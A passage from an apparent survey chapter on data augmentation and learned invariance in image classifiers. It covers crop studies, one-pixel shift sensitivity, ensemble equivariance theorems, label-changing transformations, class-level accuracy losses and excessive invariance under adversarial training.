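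$$\text{Inv}_T = \frac{b - d\big(f(x), f(Tx)\big)}{b}.$$

The score is 1 if the representation does not move, and 0 if the altered copy is as far from its original as an unrelated picture is. If the altered copy is 0.2 from its original and the baseline distance between unrelated pictures is 0.8, the score is 0.75. If training halves the baseline to 0.4 and leaves the first distance at 0.2, the score drops to 0.5. The score can therefore change only because the distance between unrelated pictures changed.

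The Lie derivative, which Gruver and colleagues turned into a test of networks in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), concerns very small transformations. For a classifier and a rotation $R_r$ by an angle $r$, it is the slope of the output against the angle, taken at the unrotated image:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{f(R_r x) - f(x)}{r}.$$

If the output should rotate with the input, one rotates it back before comparing, as *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) explains in adapting the method to changes of sampling frequency. The local equivariance error is the size of the slope, scaled by the size of the output and averaged over a dataset. Because slopes obey the chain rule, one can also calculate how much each layer contributes to the error.

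Gruver and colleagues describe the Lie derivative as only a proxy for strict equivariance. A network whose output stays constant up to 5 degrees of rotation and then jumps has zero slope at small angles but fails at 10 degrees. If the output oscillates between 0.90 and 0.91 many times per degree, the slope is steep almost everywhere even though the network's answer never changes. A claim that a network is invariant to rotation is therefore incomplete without the measure and the range of angles.

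### What random resized crops teach

The random resized crops that raised the accuracy of Bouchacourt and colleagues' ResNet-18 vary in both size and position. For each training image of width $W$ and height $H$, the program draws a fraction $s$ of the image's area, between 0.08 and 1, and an aspect ratio $r$. It then cuts out a rectangle with sides $\sqrt{sWHr}$ and $\sqrt{sWH/r}$ at a random position. With $s = 1/4$, rescaling makes objects roughly twice as wide and twice as tall. Training on these crops nominally teaches the model invariance to position and size.

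To separate the two, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained the same network with each part of the procedure on its own:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63.49 |
| Crop of random size, always in the centre | 67.84 |
| Crop of fixed size at a random place | 67.93 |
| Random shifts of up to 30% | 69.14 |
| Random shifts, then a central crop of random size | 69.30 |
| Random resized crop | 70.05 |

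Shifts alone bring 5.65 of the 6.56 points. This is odd, because a convolutional network ought to cope with shifts already.

The distribution of $s$ also matters. When Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the range from 0.08 to 1 but favoured small crops so heavily that the average crop covered about 16% of the picture, accuracy fell to 63.74%, about the same as without augmentation. The set of transformations and the nominal invariance were unchanged. The researchers attribute the drop to objects looking much larger in training than in testing.

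They then measured invariance itself in the ResNet-18 and in a vision transformer, before and after training. Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes of appearance such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation and shear. Average invariance to zooming in did not change. The standard augmentation of crops and mirroring slightly increased invariance to shifts and had mixed effects on invariance to most other transformations. It barely raised invariance to scale, even though each training image appeared at a different size each time. Most of the invariance came from training on the photographs, with or without augmentation. Architecture made little difference, though the transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet-18.

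Photographs can teach invariance because two pictures of the same class differ in many ways. Dogs appear in sun and in shade, so a network that has to label them all "dog" must learn to ignore the lighting. It has no such need to ignore orientation, because dogs seldom appear upside down. To test this, Bouchacourt and colleagues took pairs of images from one class and looked for transformations that made the second image's representation more similar to the first's. No single transformation did so across all classes. The best transformation for each class raised similarity by 3.4% on average, and 78% of these changed colour or lighting rather than geometry. For velvet, wool and similar fabrics, which have no right way up, the best transformation was rotation.

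Training had made the networks more invariant to the transformations that ranked high in this search. That supports the account, but the method itself may partly produce this link. The search measured similarity in a trained network's representations, and most transformations lower that similarity. A transformation that the network is already invariant to leaves it unchanged, and so ranks above most of the others.

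If the variations differ from class to class, one augmentation can't suit every class. On average, 12.3% of ImageNet classes had lower accuracy with random resized crops than without, by as much as 22 points. Bouchacourt and colleagues found no clear pattern among the classes that lost accuracy.

### Right answers from unstable representations

Bouchacourt and colleagues looked at one layer near the output. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, measured every layer of a nine-layer convolutional network. They had trained it on CIFAR-10 with strong augmentation that changed geometry, contrast and brightness. At each layer $l$ they took the mean squared difference $d^{(l)}$ between the network's values for a test image and for an altered copy $G(x_i)$, and divided it by the average difference between that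 image and all $N$ test images:

$$\sigma_i^{(l)} = 1 - \frac{d^{(l)}\big(x_i, G(x_i)\big)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} d^{(l)}(x_i, x_j)}.$$

One can compute the same invariance score for the raw pixels. The network classified 91.5% of the test images correctly, but none of its layers was more invariant than the pixels. The alterations used to measure invariance were milder versions of those in its training.

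A network can be accurate without being internally invariant because its answer depends only on which class score is highest, and everything else in the network may change from one copy of an image to the next. This instability did not help the network. Hernández-García and colleagues trained a second network with an extra penalty on differences between copies, and it had much more stable layers and an accuracy of 92.2%.

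*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports a similar gap at the output. Networks trained with augmentation learned to solve a task that required invariance, but their raw class scores still varied between transformed copies of an image. The parts of the image that influenced the decision were also less consistent across copies than in networks with invariance built in.

Rotating an image can change a model's representation of it without changing the top label. How much this matters depends on the use. A stable label is enough for an engineer who needs nothing else, but a program that searches for similar pictures by comparing representations will treat the image and its rotated copy as different, even if both are labeled correctly.

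### One-pixel shifts

Even the top answer is less stable than one would expect. Azulay and Weiss downloaded six ready-made convolutional networks from two software libraries and tested them on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. They changed each picture by a single pixel, in one of four ways:

- Cut a random square out of the picture, rescale it, and then cut it again one pixel further along the diagonal.
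- Shrink the picture until its shorter side is 100 pixels, paste it at a random place on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and move it by one pixel.
- Do the same, but fill the background with colours estimated from the picture's edges.
- Leave the shrunken picture in place and enlarge it by one pixel.

People can't see the difference between the two versions, but the networks often gave different answers. The following percentages, for the first two tests, are the shares of pictures on which the top answer changed.

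| Network | Shifted crop | Shifted small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Keras | 5 | 11 |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

Near-ties between the top two classes don't explain these flips, since on the small pictures the one-pixel shift changed the ResNet-50s' probability for the original top class by about 9 percentage points on average. Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of tiny shift to every picture and counted the flips, whereas the grid attacks on rotations search for the worst setting for each image.

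Neither convolution nor training on random crops made these networks invariant to shifts, though these are the two usual reasons to expect such invariance.

### How subsampling breaks the built-in invariance

A convolutional layer produces maps of responses, one of which might show how strongly each part of the picture looks like an eye. If the picture shifts by one pixel, each map shifts by one pixel too. Many networks end by averaging each map over all positions, and shifting a map does not change its average. A network made only of such steps would be exactly invariant to shifts, except for effects at the borders.

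Real networks also subsample to save computation, with several layers keeping only every second value in each direction. Suppose an eye detector responds only when the eye is exactly at its centre. If the layer keeps the even positions, it registers an eye at pixel 40 but misses the same eye at pixel 41. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, the subsampling steps multiply to a factor of 60, so exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

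The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. By the sampling theorem, subsampling loses nothing if at least two samples remain for each cycle of the finest wave pattern in the signal. Azulay and Weiss prove that the average over the remaining positions is then invariant to shifts. They also use a small example to show why this doesn't guarantee invariance in a neural network. Blurring a single spike in a row of zeros with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0), or (1, 6, 1, 0) if the spike was one place further to the left. Both rows add up to 8, so the total is still invariant. But neural networks apply a threshold after each layer. If the next step passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6.

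In 2019 Zhang added blur before the subsampling steps of several networks, which made them much more stable under shifts on CIFAR-10 but only somewhat more stable on ImageNet. When Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred ImageNet networks on small pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of their predictions. A small network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at around 80%, but removing subsampling would take too much computation for pictures of normal size.

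### Invariance for familiar images

The networks could still have learned invariance from their training crops. A crop and the same crop shifted by one pixel were equally likely to appear in training, so the augmented loss penalised any difference between the networks' outputs for the two, but only on training images.

Azulay and Weiss therefore distinguish two kinds of invariance that the augmented loss does not separate. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. Their example is a classifier that uses only a picture's power spectrum, which records how much of each wave pattern the picture contains but not where the pattern lies. A partially invariant system does this only for patterns that resemble its training data. Their example is a support vector machine trained with augmentation.

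Results from Azulay and Weiss suggest that the ImageNet networks are only partially invariant. When they pasted pictures onto a black background at close to the usual size, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of the networks' predictions. At 100 pixels, a size that was rare in training, the same change altered about 30% of the newer networks' predictions.

The second result comes from ordinary crops. Test pictures were ranked as more typical the closer their representations were to those of their ten most similar training pictures. A one-pixel shift changed hardly any answers on the most typical pictures, but nearly 30% on the least typical. What is typical depends on how photographers usually frame their subjects. Almost all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in close-up with the face in the middle, so a terrier in the corner of a wide shot is atypical.

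Predictions on atypical pictures are probably less stable partly because those pictures are harder, so the network is already close to changing its prediction. But the average change in probability also rose with atypicality. Azulay and Weiss also used one network's confidence to predict how stable the other networks would be, and it seemed to be a worse predictor than similarity to the training pictures.

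Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of augmentation. One shrank the training images and placed them on a black background, and the other enlarged and cropped them. Each augmentation made the network more stable mainly at the image sizes used in its training. They saw no sign that either network had become invariant to shifts in general.

Other measurements are somewhat more favorable to augmentation. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) compares networks trained on rotated images with networks that have random weights and with networks that have rotation invariance built in. On data unlike the training set, the augmented networks' representations were far more invariant than the random ones and only a little less invariant than the built-in ones. The paper concludes that learned invariance "mildly generalizes" to such data. This does not contradict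 the finding about flipped answers, because this test measures how much a representation changes, while a flipped answer counts as a full failure. Results on unfamiliar data also vary between training runs. In Lyle and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits, invariance varied much more on pictures of clothing than on new digits across networks that differed only in their random starting point.

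### From large classes to small ones

A network might also transfer an invariance from one class to another. Training on thousands of rotated images of one letter could in principle make it invariant to rotations of other letters too. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed training images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had five, and repeated this with 30 random orders of the classes. They rotated every image by a random angle in one version of the dataset, varied the brightness of the background in another, and made the strokes thicker or thinner in a third.

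Each training image was altered once and then kept fixed, so this was not augmentation, which draws a new alteration each time an image is used. The purpose was to see what networks learn from limited variation.

For all three alterations, the networks were far more invariant, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, on new images from large classes than on new images from small ones. Showing the small classes more often during training reduced the gap, but most of it remained. Small classes have fewer characters as well as fewer alterations, so Zhou and colleagues also built datasets in which every class had the same number of original images and only the number of altered versions differed. They found the same pattern, which means the networks' invariance on a class depended mainly on how much variation they had seen in that class.

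Augmentation can make up for the lack of variety in small classes when a program can make the change, because it supplies endless variation for every class. With newly generated changes in stroke thickness throughout training, average accuracy across classes rose from 39.5% to 53.6%, but with newly generated backgrounds it rose only from 42.2% to 44.2%. No simple program can put a dog in a different room or turn it to show its other side, so for such changes the small classes depend on whatever the network carries over from the large ones.

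### A pose that one class never shows

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, studied the problem using a single missing pose. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight angles, then trained networks on nine classes at every angle and on the remaining class, say the fives, at every angle except upright. A network that had learned what rotation does would recognise an upright five.

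Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, leaving out each of the ten classes in turn. All three did about as well on ordinary test images as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than a thousand passes did not help. Accuracy on the missing pose gradually improved with more angles, and therefore smaller steps between them.

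Their explanation uses a theory of networks with infinitely many neurons per layer. Training such a network amounts to kernel regression. A fixed function, which depends on the architecture, scores the similarity of any two images, and the prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights computed from these similarities. Take one digit from each of two classes, label them +1 and −1, and rotate each to $N$ angles. Perin and Deny treat the $2N$ images as points on a circle on which the two classes alternate. If training omits one of the images, the error of the prediction for it is

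$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

The $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities. Each measures how strongly the kernel responds to one wave pattern around the circle. $\lambda_N$ is the eigenvalue for the fastest wave, which switches sign at every step as the labels do. The angle brackets denote the average over all waves. If the error is below 1, the network picks the right class.

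With two angles per digit there are four images, so the eigenvalues can be calculated by hand. Let $a$ be the similarity between images of different digits and $b$ the similarity between a digit and its rotated copy, scaled so that every image has similarity 1 with itself. The eigenvalues are $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ (twice) and $\lambda_N = 1-2a+b$.

| $a$, to the other digit | $b$, to its own copy | Error | Prediction (should be +1) |
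|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the missing image looks more like the other digit than like its own rotated copy, and the network misclassifies it. This can happen with real digits, since an upside-down 4 can resemble a 6 more than it resembles an upright 4. In the second row, the two digits are less alike, and the prediction is barely correct. In the third row, the digit's own copies are closer together, as they are when the steps between angles are small. The formula uses only similarities, so it has no term for a rule such as "digits keep their label when they turn", however many other digits obey it.

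Real digits don't alternate evenly on a circle, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make the formula apply. The formula still tracked the errors of the infinite networks closely, and it roughly predicted how the accuracy of ordinary trained networks would rise with the number of angles. It was less accurate for a convolutional network that averages each response map over all positions. That network made very small errors on the missing pose, perhaps because small sections of a digit's strokes look alike at different angles.

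The theory assumes that the similarity function stays fixed during training, but in practice finite networks change it. Perin and Deny can't rule out that some networks learn symmetries this way, especially on larger datasets. They cite a 2025 study by Ollikka and colleagues in which people beat the best deep networks and most vision-language models at recognising objects in unusual poses. The image encoders that Qiu and colleagues examined in 2026 produced less and less similar features as a character turned. Both results show that models still lack full invariance to pose, but they don't explain why, because neither shows which poses were in the training data.

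### Averages over many networks

A theorem in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) seems to suggest the opposite. It concerns ensembles that average the outputs of networks trained from different random starting points. If the training set contains every image under every transformation in a group, an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks is exactly invariant to those transformations. This holds at any point in training and for any input, including images unlike anything in the training set.

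If a fully connected network is trained on every picture at all four quarter turns, its output averaged over all random starting weights is the same at each angle. A short argument shows why without the full proof. Take a network with random starting weights, and a twin whose first-layer weights are the same but turned by 90 degrees. The twin's output on a turned picture equals the first network's output on the upright one. Both sets of starting weights are equally likely. Turning the training set only reorders it, so the two networks remain twins throughout training. The average includes every network along with its twins for the other angles, so turning a picture by 90 degrees doesn't change the average output.

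An ensemble can be nearly invariant to rotation even when its members are not. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid is rotated by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of single networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy, compared with 0.8% for a large ensemble.

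They also trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of rotations, out of 4, 8 or 16, at which the network gave the same answer as for the upright digit.

| | 4 angles | 8 angles | 16 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, one network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, average of 100 networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
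| Rotation built into the architecture | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

With 8 and 16 angles, even the built-in invariance is imperfect, because interpolation changes the picture slightly. The single networks still kept their answer at about 80% to 85% of the angles on images of an entirely different kind. No answer could be correct in this test, because digits and clothing share no classes. The ensemble's answers were consistent, and the theorem guarantees only consistency on unfamiliar images.

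Gerken and Kessel's proof assumes infinite width and a fixed training set, while engineers usually draw new random transformations at every step. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), by Nordenfors and Flinth, removes both conditions for a wide range of architectures. The result still requires averaging over networks with different starting points. In Gerken and Kessel's bound for a finite ensemble, halving the permitted deviation takes four times as many networks.

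Perin and Deny's networks failed because of a gap in the training data, not because they were single networks. Their formula already describes an ensemble, since kernel regression gives the average prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks. If every digit appears at every angle, rotating the whole training set gives the same set, and the twins stay matched. But if the upright fives are missing, rotating the set moves the gap to another angle, and the argument no longer holds. In both results, then, a network does not work out a symmetry from examples of it. An ensemble becomes invariant when someone has applied the complete set of transformations to every class.

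Ordinary augmentation rarely meets that condition. Random crops discard part of the picture, and rotations of up to 30 degrees do not form a group, so transforming the training set does not give the same set again in either case. Engineers also usually deploy one network, and the theorem does not cover individual members of the ensemble. Azulay and Weiss tested single networks trained with augmentation that did not meet the condition, so the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts they found does not contradict the theorem.

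## Transformations that change the right answer

Rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn makes it a 9, which violates the assumption that augmentation keeps the right answer. A network that was fully invariant to rotation could not tell the two digits apart, so training that successfully teaches this invariance makes the network worse at recognizing them.

### What the loss does with a 6 and a 9

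Suppose that a 9 is exactly a 6 upside down, that the two digits are equally common, and that the program rotates them through the full circle. The shared shape then appears at every angle, half the time with the label 6 and half the time with the label 9. If the network gives 6 a probability of $p$ and 9 the rest, its average cross-entropy loss on the shape is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p).$$

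This is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A larger network or longer training can't lower it further, because nothing in the picture separates the two cases. If 6s were three times as common as 9s, the best $p$ would be 0.75, and the network would label both digits as 6, getting every 9 wrong.

Premise 2 holds fully here because the output is the same at every angle. If all ten digits are equally common in the test set, the model could still reach 90% clean accuracy by classifying half of the 6s and 9s and all of the other digits correctly. Overall accuracy alone would not show that every error was on a 6 or a 9.

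Smaller rotations avoid the conflict. A 6 and a 9 differ by half a turn, so if the program rotates each by up to $\theta$ in either direction, their copies overlap only when $\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. At a limit of 120 degrees, half of the copies could be either digit, but an upright 6 still appears only with the label 6.

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, observed such a threshold with pictures of two video-game characters. The class depended on the character and on whether it was upright or upside down, and the pictures were already rotated by up to 45 degrees from those positions. The loss stayed flat as long as the added rotation kept upright and upside-down pictures distinct, and rose sharply beyond that point. This pattern allows their method to learn the permitted range from the data. A network with full rotation invariance built in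 could not tell an upright character from an upside-down one.

### Crops and colour changes

A random crop can make an image's label wrong in two ways. It can miss the labeled object, as when a crop of a dog photograph shows only lawn but keeps the label "dog". It can also show something that belongs to another class. ImageNet has classes for cars and for car wheels, and a tight crop of a car can look just like a typical photograph of a wheel.

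In the second case, as with the two digits, similar images get different labels. Suppose that in each pass through the data the network sees 160 close-ups of wheels cropped from larger pictures, 60 labeled "wheel" and 100 labeled "car". The best probability of "car" for a close-up of a wheel is then 100/160, or 0.625, so the network classifies wheels as cars. MixUp has a similar problem when a blend of two images looks like a third class.

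Changing the hue of a car is harmless, since cars come in many colours. The same change can make a ripe tomato look unripe, or alter the colour of a mole, which is part of how dermatologists judge it.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, tested six pretrained networks on cropped pictures to estimate how much cropping each ImageNet class tolerates. On average, the networks began to fail when less than about 30% of the picture remained. Some classes stayed recognisable at 8%, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. Classes also differed in how much Cutout and random colour change they tolerated. The six networks largely agreed, but they had all learned from the same dataset, and a person might recognise objects in crops where the networks fail.

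Balestriero and colleagues also prove that if some altered copies no longer match their labels, a network that fits every copy perfectly has not learned the true classification. This follows because the network gives those copies their old labels, which are now wrong. The theorem doesn't cover the fully rotated 6 and 9, since no network can fit two contradictory labels for the same picture.

### Classes that lose accuracy

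To measure the harm, Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops, lowering the minimum crop size from 100% of the picture to 8% and training 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose as the minimum crop size shrank, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so each drop represents about 11 photographs. Averaging over 20 networks removes most of the random variation from training, but the results still depend on which photographs were chosen for each class.

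Most classes benefited from crops. For 4.5% of classes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that crops had raised accuracy, at the 95% confidence level. The figure was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for a small ConvNeXt, so the harm depends on the architecture. Bouchacourt and colleagues reported 12.3% for a ResNet-18, but they counted any drop in accuracy, including some that may be due to chance.

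The harm can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained a new last layer to recognise the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. On one class, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had used crops. One extreme case among 10,000 classes is weak evidence about the typical class, but it may be the class that an engineer cares about.

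Changed labels can't be the only cause. Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, doesn't alter the images, yet 30.3% of classes showed no benefit from it in the same test on the ResNet-50. A drop in one class's accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that premise 1 has failed without also looking at the mistakes.

### What the network confuses

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) did so and found that much of the reported harm came from the scoring. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even when it shows several objects or fits several classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with newer labels, for which human annotators had checked all the plausible answers for each photograph.

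Under the tightest crops, the 50 most affected classes lost an average of 5 points on the original labels but only 1 point on the new ones. With the new labels, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. The barn spider's accuracy in these experiments fell from 63% to 47% on the original labels, but on the new ones it was highest with the tightest crops.

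By these measures, between a fifth and a half of the effect remains. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 classes for having lost accuracy on the original labels, which favours classes with faulty labels.

They also sorted the confusions that grew with tighter crops, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable:

- About 53% were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok.
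- About 21% were between things that often appear together. A crop of an academic gown may show only the mortarboard, and the network then answers "academic gown" when it sees a mortarboard alone.
- About 16% were between classes that mean nearly the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".
- About 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

With better labels, the sunglasses confusion and many of those between objects that appear together no longer count as mistakes. But more than half of the confusions are between distinct classes, such as wok and frying pan, and these are mostly real mistakes. Rare classes may be at particular risk, as the 9s were when 6s outnumbered them. ImageNet has 104 classes with fewer training pictures than the rest, and about a fifth of them were among the most affected.

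### Which class to crop less

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that cropping harmed, those classes still lost accuracy. They concluded that cropping the other classes was enough to bias the whole network.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain more specifically that the remedy changed the wrong class, because the problem came from cropping the car photographs. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped even removes some correctly labeled close-ups. If their number in the example above fell from 60 to 20, the best probability of "car" would rise from 0.625 to 0.83.

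They therefore looked for classes, such as "car", that the network wrongly chose more often as crops became tighter. For each class, they picked the crop setting with the fewest total mistakes, counting both pictures wrongly assigned to the class and pictures of the class that the network missed. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 |
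|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| None for the classes that suffer | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Adjusted for 50 classes chosen too often | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

Adjusting the crops for 50 classes recovers 2.4 points of accuracy on the affected classes and lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points. Using milder crops for every class recovers 5.2 points but lowers overall accuracy by 2.1. The gain may be somewhat smaller on new photographs, since Kirichenko and colleagues appear to have picked the settings on the same validation images they used for the final scores. On a small vision transformer, adjusting the crops for only ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

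### Excessive invariance

Networks can also ignore important differences when no augmentation has taught them to. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish nuisance changes to an image, which preserve the right answer, from semantic changes, which alter it, as judged by a human. A network is excessively invariant when its output stays the same under a semantic change.

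Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a network can give the same answer for pictures of different things. They used an invertible network, which loses no information and can therefore run backwards from its output to a picture. Its output contains 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that the classification doesn't use. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-18, and a gradient search produced pictures with a similar effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

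The cross-entropy loss is part of the explanation. Once a network predicts the label well from a few features, using the others lowers the loss very little. But these pictures were deliberately constructed, so they don't show how often a network ignores a semantic change that occurs naturally.

Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. It relies on premise 1, assuming that every pixel change within the limit $\varepsilon$ preserves the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the size of a pixel change is a poor guide to whether it changes the right answer. Suppose a harmless change to the background has size 0.4, while redrawing a 3 as a 5 takes only 0.3. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the network may still fail on the new background, but raising $\varepsilon$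 to 0.4 trains the network to label the 5 as a 3.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. A program altered each digit to resemble the nearest digit of another class, and one of the researchers also altered some by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. When pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

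One published defence came with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on test images stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. On the hand-made images, its answers matched people's only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answer as the original label, even when people now see a different digit.

The trade-off also appeared across a range of networks. Networks adversarially trained with larger pixel changes agreed with people less often about the redrawn digits, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network. The evidence is thinner for photographs, because a limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that some CIFAR-10 defences aiming at 32/255 are already too invariant.

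Augmentation that respects premise 1 can help here. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, which made it harder for the network to fit the training digits while ignoring large pixel changes. These networks agreed with people more often than adversarially trained networks without augmentation, but less often than a network without adversarial training.

### Testing for both failures

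Excessive invariance is the opposite of the failure that Azulay and Weiss found, where a one-pixel shift changed a network's answer. A tester can tell them apart by asking what should have happened:

| | Network's answer stays the same | Network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer stays the same | Intended | Under-learned invariance |
| Right answer changes | Excessive invariance | Intended, if the new answer is right |

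The usual invariance measures cover only alterations that should leave the label unchanged. A network that answers "6" at every angle gets a perfect score on them. Testing alterations that should change the label requires altered images with new correct labels, which people have to supply in most cases. Digits are an easy case because an upright 6 should stay a 6 after a turn of 20 degrees and become a 9 after a turn of 180.

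The same kind of network can be too sensitive to some changes and too invariant to others. Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network was far too sensitive to rotations and shifts after adversarial training, and the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested were too invariant to redrawn strokes.

### Left and right in medical and other images

Engineers often mirror medical images, although the body is not symmetrical. A mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the right, as in the rare condition dextrocardia. *MNet-10*, a study of augmentation for medical images, notes that flips are common even though clinicians would almost never see a flipped MRI scan.

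Unrealistic training pictures can be harmless. *MOO* (2026) is about recognizing individual cows from photographs. Mirroring a picture of a cow's left flank produces what looks like a right flank, but the cow's real right flank has a different coat pattern. Networks trained on one flank still scored about the same with and without mirrored pictures. This may be because the mirrored coat doesn't match any other cow in the dataset, so its label doesn't conflict with another class.

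Mirroring a picture can make the target wrong when the target depends on left and right. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a system that takes a picture before and after an edit, along with the written edit instruction, and marks the altered region. Its augmentation mirrored the pictures and the marked region but not the instruction, so an instruction about the cup on the left could accompany a picture with the cup on the right. About 5.7% of the instructions named a side. Turning off mirroring for those examples improved agreement with human markings on most measures.

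Where possible, it is better to change the label along with the picture. In a common form of vertigo, doctors can tell which ear is affected from the direction the eyes twist. *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV* reports that mirrored recordings raised a classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 91.59% to 93.99%. The score rose by 3.62 points for the left ear and 2.38 for the right. These gains would be hard to explain unless the left and right labels had been swapped too, which would make equivariance the training target.

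Other medical results are harder to interpret because they are averaged over all classes. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) sorted augmentations into effective, ineffective and harmful ones, and found that performance gradually declined as the training mixture included more of the weaker ones. *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) reports that augmenting 600 chest X-rays lowered the accuracy of COVID-19 classifiers on test images by an average of 24.75%. These averages can't show whether an alteration changed the diagnosis or whether performance fell more for one disease than for another. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' missed cases and false alarms for each class.

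## Why augmentations that imitate nothing in the world still help

In 1992, Bellegarda and colleagues justified augmentation in speech recognition by saying that the altered data was close enough to the original to count as extra data. This reasoning doesn't cover MixUp, which blends two photographs, or Cutout, which covers part of one with a flat grey square, because no camera produces such images. Invariance can't explain MixUp either, since the target label changes with the blend. The competing explanations concern how the altered images relate to real ones, MixUp's linear interpolation between two labels, and the effect of extra variation on training.

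### Affinity and diversity

If resemblance to real images were what mattered, the mildest augmentations should work best. To test this, Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, measured two properties of each augmentation. For affinity, they trained a network $m$ on unaltered images and tested it on a validation set $D$ and on a copy $D'$ in which they had altered every image once:

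$$\text{affinity} = \frac{A(m, D')}{A(m, D)},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A network that scores 90% on the originals and 72% on the altered images gives an affinity of 0.8. Affinity depends on the network as well as the images, so an alteration that changes many pixels but no answers has an affinity of 1.

Diversity compares the final training loss with and without the augmentation:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{L_{\text{augmented}}}{L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

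The idea is that varied images are harder to fit, so they leave a higher loss.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and more than 220 on ImageNet, most of them single operations at different strengths. Neither affinity nor diversity predicted accuracy by itself. On CIFAR-10, for example, Cutout with a 16-pixel square and rotating half of the images by 45 degrees both had affinities below 0.83, but each raised accuracy by more than two points. Affinity and diversity together predicted accuracy much better. At a given diversity, higher affinity consistently led to higher accuracy, and at a given affinity, more diversity generally did too.

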